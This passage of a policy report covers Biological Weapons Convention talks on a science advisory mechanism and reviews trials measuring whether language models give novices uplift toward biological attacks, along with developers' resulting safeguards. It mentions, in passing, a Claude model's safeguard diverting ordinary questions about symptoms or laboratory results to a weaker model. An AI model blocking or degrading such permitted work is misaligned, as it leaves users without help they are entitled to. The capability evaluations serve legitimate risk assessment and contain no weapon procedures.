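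Governments disagreed over several of these controls. Some delegations wanted to remove "by consensus" from the sentence on themes, because the phrase would have the Working Group telling a future Review Conference how to make decisions. Some wanted to let the annual meeting set up temporary groups, while others wanted to leave this to the Review Conference. Delegates also asked what would happen if a Review Conference could not agree on a task the mechanism depended on. In 2016 states had handled a similar failure by passing the question to the next annual meeting.

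The mechanism would also need regular renewal. According to a United Nations transcript, the wording that Meyer read out in August 2026 said the Review Conference would review the mechanism's work and "decide on the renewal of its mandate". Some delegates had wanted the mechanism to continue until states chose to end it. With renewal by consensus, a government that disliked the experts' findings on AI or any other subject could close the body by withholding its agreement.

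Even without such trouble, an official assessment of AI would take time. If the 2027 Review Conference set up the mechanism, governments would have to nominate experts, the Review Group would meet, and the committee would then meet twice. Its first report would probably reach states at the end of 2028, more than nine years after Pauwels spoke about AI in Geneva.

### Why states adopted nothing in 2025

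Russia's reading of the Working Group's mandate had already been an obstacle in December 2024. The search did not cover the daily reports on that session, so Russia's exact argument is unclear, but the mandate leaves room for dispute. Under paragraph 16 of the 2022 Final Document, the group adopts a report "at the completion of its work". Paragraphs 18 and 19 call for recommendations on the two mechanisms but do not specify when. A delegation could therefore argue that states may agree on the mechanisms first, or that the mechanisms must wait until states agree on everything else, including verification.

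The science mechanism would have been difficult to separate from the Article X mechanism. States called for both in 2022 in nearly identical words, and some delegates insisted on giving them equal prominence. By 2026 negotiators were reordering paragraphs so that the two decisions matched. Governments that mainly wanted scientific warnings about new threats therefore also had to agree on how a cooperation fund would work, who would sit on its 20-member steering group, and what rights donors would have in that group.

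The link made some practical sense, because under the October draft the steering group would consult the science mechanism to find discoveries that could open up new areas of cooperation. For example, if the scientists identified a useful AI tool for diagnosing disease, a country could ask the fund to pay for training in it. But the link also meant that a dispute over sanctions or export licences could delay scientific advice on AI, even if no government objected to the advice itself.

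In December 2025 the Working Group ran out of time before finishing its paragraph-by-paragraph review of Meyer's 29-page draft of 1 December. On Wednesday, the third day, delegates had nearly reached the bottom of page 9 (CBW Events, *‘Slow, slow, park, park, slow’*, 2025). They reached page 15 on Thursday, with an evening session, and were starting page 21 when the meeting closed at 17.49 on Friday. They spent almost all of Friday on the Article X mechanism, so the plenary apparently never reached the details of the science mechanism that followed it.

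The session adopted only a procedural report. By then about half of the draft was green, the colour Meyer used for text that delegates had provisionally accepted in a formal meeting. Guthrie blamed much of the delay on repetition, and said that Iran in particular kept proposing amendments that no other delegation had supported earlier. He also criticised the few delegations that wanted all the follow-up work to be decided by consensus. The consensus requirement had allowed the United States to halt the verification talks in 2001, although a number of delegations wanted to continue.

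### The sessions of 2026

The group met again from 9 to 13 February 2026. Meyer limited speakers to three minutes on any paragraph, with two more minutes if someone proposed new wording. Over the week, the share of text that delegates had accepted formally or informally rose from about 60% to 75%. They settled the size and funding of the Reporting Committee but not how to choose its members. Russia suggested that the session had been only a "first reading", but Meyer firmly rejected this.

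Guthrie nearly headlined his last report from the session "arguing over phrasing while biothreats develop". He thought a few delegations were holding back a package that most supported. Several organisations had taught delegates how scientific advice works before the 2022 Review Conference, but he noted that diplomats regularly change posts and perhaps only a handful of those delegates were still present.

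At the August session, Meyer mentioned the reports of AI-designed viruses and warned of a gap between what AI could do and states' ability to understand and govern it. He told delegates that closing this gap was "precisely why our work here matters". The daily reports do not record any delegation taking up the point, though much of that week's negotiation was private.

The Pakistan-led science group made some of the clearest progress. Delegates agreed that the Review Group would report to states every year and that the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. They also accepted wording on the Review Group's topics, the committee's composition and the replacement of members who leave. Only the United States would not accept a compromise on geographical and gender balance among the experts. The secretariat calculated that delegates had formally or informally accepted 93.5% of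 the text by the end of the session.

That figure overstates how close agreement was. Acceptance was provisional, and on the first day of the session several delegations had declined to confirm paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks. The remaining text included the hardest questions: sanctions and export restrictions, the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting, and whether verification measures must be legally binding.

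Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, warned on his last working day in Geneva that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie reported that individual delegates were already wondering about other forums, and suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as an obvious choice. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so states could arrange scientific advice under it without negotiating a matching cooperation mechanism. But the countries that value Article X most would have little reason to agree to the move.

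The tenth session opened on 7 December 2026 with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. He warned that AI and advances in biotechnology were making biology's destructive power "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. In the records searched, this is the first remark about AI by a UN official to a meeting of the Convention's states.

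Guterres urged states to agree on the report that week, so that the 2027 Review Conference could put it into effect without delay, and to give the new mechanisms enough people and money. He did not ask for a special measure on AI. He speaks for the UN, not for the Convention's members, so his warning is no better evidence than Meyer's of what states thought. The search for this report covered the newspaper's account of the opening and UNODA's page for the meeting, and did not find the outcome of the session.

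## Published evidence on AI and biological weapons, set against what delegates cited

When António Guterres warned in December 2026 that AI was making biology's destructive power "more accessible", researchers had been testing that idea for about three years. Their trials show that language models help beginners answer hard biology questions, but have not shown that they help beginners complete laboratory work. None of the government texts that the search covered in full cites any of these trials. Of eight outside findings and events between 2019 and 2026, only two clearly came up in a formal meeting of the Convention, one four months later and the other 11 months later. An invited speaker raised one, and the chair of the Working Group raised the other.

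### Early warnings, protein structures and chatbots

In *Bio Plus X*, published by SIPRI in March 2019, Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin examined how biology was merging with 3D printing, AI and robotics. They concluded that the existing rules were "ill-equipped" for the risks and wanted the Convention to have a scientific advisory board. They also warned against exaggerating the danger, because anyone using these technologies for a weapon would still need a lot of expertise.

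Eleonore Pauwels, who wrote a background paper for the SIPRI study, spoke about AI at MX2 four months after the study came out. The study's list of three technologies had been available to delegates for more than five years when India named the same three in August 2024. Indian officials may not have taken their list from SIPRI, since people often group these technologies together.

The next advance was AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind. A protein is a chain that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In a blind competition in November 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods, and its developers published the method in July 2021. Tools for predicting protein shapes and for designing proteins soon multiplied. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a count of 1,107 AI-enabled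 biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many of them in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the third day of the Ninth Review Conference. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, June 2023) distinguished the risks of language models from those of biological design tools. Language models might help untrained people, first by supplying information and later by guiding their laboratory work. Sandbrink worried more about the two being combined, which could make biological agents more harmful and accessible to more people. The trials described below tested language models, so they provide little evidence about what an expert could do with a specialised design tool.

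### The first trials, in 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early trial for RAND, a US research institute, using language models from the summer of 2023. Fifteen three-person teams played attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and the other 11 also had one of two language models.

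Eight specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9, once for its biology and once for its practical operation. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), because an attack needs both. A plan that scored 8 for biology and 2 for operation therefore got 4 instead of the ordinary average of 5. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without AI. They thought each team's skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a language model. With only four teams in the comparison group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

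In the same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported on 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the experts among them had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. People with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers, but again the difference was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to detect any but very large effects.

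Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that both teams might have overstated their conclusions. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, although its trial had tested only planning. In 2025 RAND published the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued from examples that models could already guide a motivated user towards a weapon. Even if a model's answers are useful, showing that the user could not have done as well without it requires a comparison group.

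### Later trials, on screen and in the laboratory

Later researchers used newer models and, in most cases, more people. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners difficult problems to solve on a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had beginners spend eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks modelled on producing a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon had 527 people write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked biologists with doctorates to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure.

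In the table, a 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. A p-value of 0.64 means that chance alone would often produce a difference as large as the one observed. The comparison group had only the internet unless otherwise noted.

| Trial | Participants | Measured difference | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, January 2024 | 15 teams of three | Plans made with AI scored 0.22 points lower out of 9, according to the training company AI CERTs | p = 0.64 |
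| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students | Not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 57 beginners | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 beginners (77 with AI) | 5.2% finished the core work with AI and 6.6% without, a ratio of 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
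| Anthropic, April 2026 | 28 biologists (12 with the newest model, 10 with an older one, 6 with neither) | 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18 with the newest model, 6.6 with the older one | Newest model significantly better than internet alone; very small groups |
| Gupta and colleagues, July 2026 | 139 in the biology part (94 used AI) | No "material" improvement in biology | A pass-or-fail test, explained below |

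The two trials from February 2026 used models of about the same generation but seem to conflict, probably because one tested written answers, which a language model can supply, and the other tested laboratory work, which participants had to do by hand. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four computer tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the beginners did.

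The laboratory result is too imprecise to show whether AI helps. Only nine people finished the core work, four with AI and five without, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in success to an increase of more than two and a half times. People with AI got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

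Gupta and colleagues counted AI help as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant, covered at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a new plan with AI and when they used AI to revise an old one. Only the radiological part of the study met this standard. The result therefore does not rule out a smaller but real benefit in biology.

Experts may gain more than beginners. No biologist in Anthropic's April trial produced a complete protocol. The model working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a defensive exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists using the newest model, Claude Mythos 5, did better than all three teams that included a specialist. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only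 six teams and none worked without AI. In a separate trial of attack planning, five teams of non-experts said the model had helped them considerably, but every plan had critical gaps.

Other recent trials are too small to settle much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported a pilot with at most ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial that compared the developer's new model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It found no significant difference and concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. Comparing two AI models cannot establish that by itself, since both might be better than the internet alone.

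### Stronger safeguards and AI-designed viruses

Anthropic had run a smaller trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The group with AI did 2.53 times as well as the group without it, according to Gupta and colleagues. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) concluded that the company could not rule out a dangerous level of help, although it had not shown one, so it released the model under stricter safeguards called ASL-3.

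OpenAI applied stronger biological safeguards to its ChatGPT agent that July. Google DeepMind also updated its safety framework, with formal thresholds for higher-risk abilities, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). The companies made these decisions themselves, affecting users in many countries.

Some effects of AI safeguards resembled the restrictions that states complain about under Article X. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 switched to a less capable model for biology questions flagged as risky, sometimes including ordinary questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut such switches by about 85%. A government worried about access to peaceful biology could have raised this case in Geneva as easily as a refused export licence, but none of the statements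 covered does so.

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. These viruses do not infect people. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) dates the first AI-designed viruses to August 2026, when the subject was again in the news, 11 months after the researchers released their results.

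### How long the findings took to reach the Convention

None of the nine national statements and three US working papers that the search covered in full cites any of the eight findings, though the search did not include each finding by name. The table therefore gives the nearest mention by anyone at or around the Convention. Most of these mentions concern the same subject but do not cite the finding.

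| Finding or event | Date | Nearest mention | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI study of AI merging with biology | March 2019 | Pauwels's talk at MX2, July 2019 | 4 |
| Protein structure prediction | November 2020 | Secretariat's announcement for the New Delhi conference of October 2022, on drug design | About 22, for a related subject |
| Release of ChatGPT | November 2022 | Trieste panel, February 2024 | 15, outside the formal meetings |
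| Language models distinguished from design tools | June 2023 | Trieste panel, February 2024 | 8, outside the formal meetings |
| First controlled trials | January 2024 | None in the texts covered in full | Unknown |
| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | None in the texts covered in full | Unknown |
| AI-designed virus genomes | September 2025 | Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, chair of the Working Group, August 2026 | 11 |
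| Larger trials on screen and in the laboratory | February 2026 | None in the texts covered in full | Unknown |

A search of the nine statements and Richard Guthrie's daily reports on parts of the meetings from 2022 to 2025 found no state naming language models. The search did not cover a list of relevant scientific advances that Britain submitted on 7 August 2023. If that paper mentions ChatGPT, the gap between ChatGPT's release and the first mention falls from 15 months to eight, and the first mention becomes an official one. If it mentions AlphaFold 2, the gap between that system's unveiling and a mention of the system itself would be 32 months.

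The delay is partly due to the meeting schedule. After MX2 met in September 2021, states did not hold another dedicated debate on science until August 2023. The AI-designed genomes came out a month after the Working Group's August 2025 science debate, and delegates spent the next sessions negotiating a draft.

The length of the gaps also depended partly on chance. Each clear match in formal meetings came from one well-placed person rather than from a government's own review of the science, so either gap could easily have been years longer.

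### Whether the delay matters

*The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) calls the Convention's purpose-based definition of a biological weapon "future-proof". On this view, the ban already covered a weapon based on an AI-designed virus, so delegates did not need to hear about the 2025 genomes.

NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) takes the opposite view, that new technologies are outpacing the definition, and would expand it to cover harm to infrastructure and "cyber-biothreats". Article I may not apply, for example, to someone who spoils a stock of vaccines by hacking its refrigerators, since that person has used no biological agent or toxin. Faster scientific advice would not fix that, because states would have to decide whether they want a biological weapons treaty to cover computer attacks at all.

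The legal argument of Bijl and colleagues is convincing for weapons made from pathogens or toxins. It does not address a separate complaint that the governance of biological weapons is falling behind, which Giordano (2025) also makes in broad terms in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*. Article IV requires each state to prevent prohibited activities on its territory, and a government can't do that well without knowing which of those activities have become easier.

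Suppose a health ministry can fund either stricter checks on DNA orders or a team to test AI models. If beginners still fail mainly at laboratory work, the checks are probably the better use of the money, because they apply whatever software the customer used. If AI is making up for missing laboratory skills, testing the models becomes more urgent. The 2026 trials are directly relevant to this choice, but the 2024 trials are too old to settle it.

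Citing the evidence early would have helped little on its own. In August 2024, a delegate could have correctly said that the RAND and OpenAI trials found no significant effect. By February 2026, that statement would have been misleading about work on a computer, though still roughly right about work in a laboratory. Citing only the 4.16-fold improvement at that point would also have been misleading, because it left out the laboratory evidence. Delegates need a regularly updated assessment that covers both kinds of work.

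A gap in the Convention's record does not prove that governments were ignorant, because officials can also learn about AI from the research itself or from their own scientists. The gap probably matters most to countries that have neither AI companies nor testing institutes. Even the proposed science advisory mechanism would be slow to inform them. If its first report came at the end of 2028, as the October 2025 draft would allow, models from mid-2025 would be more than three years old.

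### Lewis's case against an AI agreement

Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis on 31 August 2026, thinks calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". Governments would need to share a view of the threat and agree that they must act on it. The Cuban Missile Crisis led them to do so over nuclear weapons, but nothing comparable has happened with AI, and China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss the risks seriously. Lewis adds that the United Nations is a poor place to start because each extra participant makes agreement harder.

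Lewis also doubts that the danger has changed much. AI may help people design more sophisticated weapons, but biological weapons remain unpredictable and hard to use, and may infect the attacker. Lewis would rather supplement existing agreements, including the Convention, than negotiate a new one.

The political part of this argument is strong, and the Working Group's record supports it. States that could not agree on language to "welcome" or "acknowledge" a voluntary code for scientists are unlikely to agree on limits for AI models. The technical part is weaker. Lewis says nobody has used a biological weapon except in one attack on a salad bar and one on a subway, but the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and Japan used biological weapons in China during the Second World War. It is also unclear whether AI leaves the difficulties of using such weapons unchanged.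 The non-expert teams in Anthropic's June 2026 trial reported the most help with delivery and the least with acquisition and production. They were judging their own paper plans, all of which had critical gaps, so their reports give some reason to doubt the technical argument but do not refute it.

The best reply to Lewis is that a treaty limiting AI is indeed out of reach, but most useful measures do not need one. Governments can already require checks on DNA orders and ask developers to test their models and share the results. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) made strengthening the Convention one of its two immediate priorities, partly because the Convention has so little money. A scientific body could also help build a shared view of the threat, which is Lewis's first condition. The Trieste panel showed that specialists from Iran and the United States can accept a common account of AI's risks.

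States would have to create the scientific body by consensus, so the governments least interested in discussing AI could block it. A formal amendment to the Convention would avoid that veto, because under Article XI it takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it. But it would bind only the states that accept it, and a government planning to misuse AI could decline.
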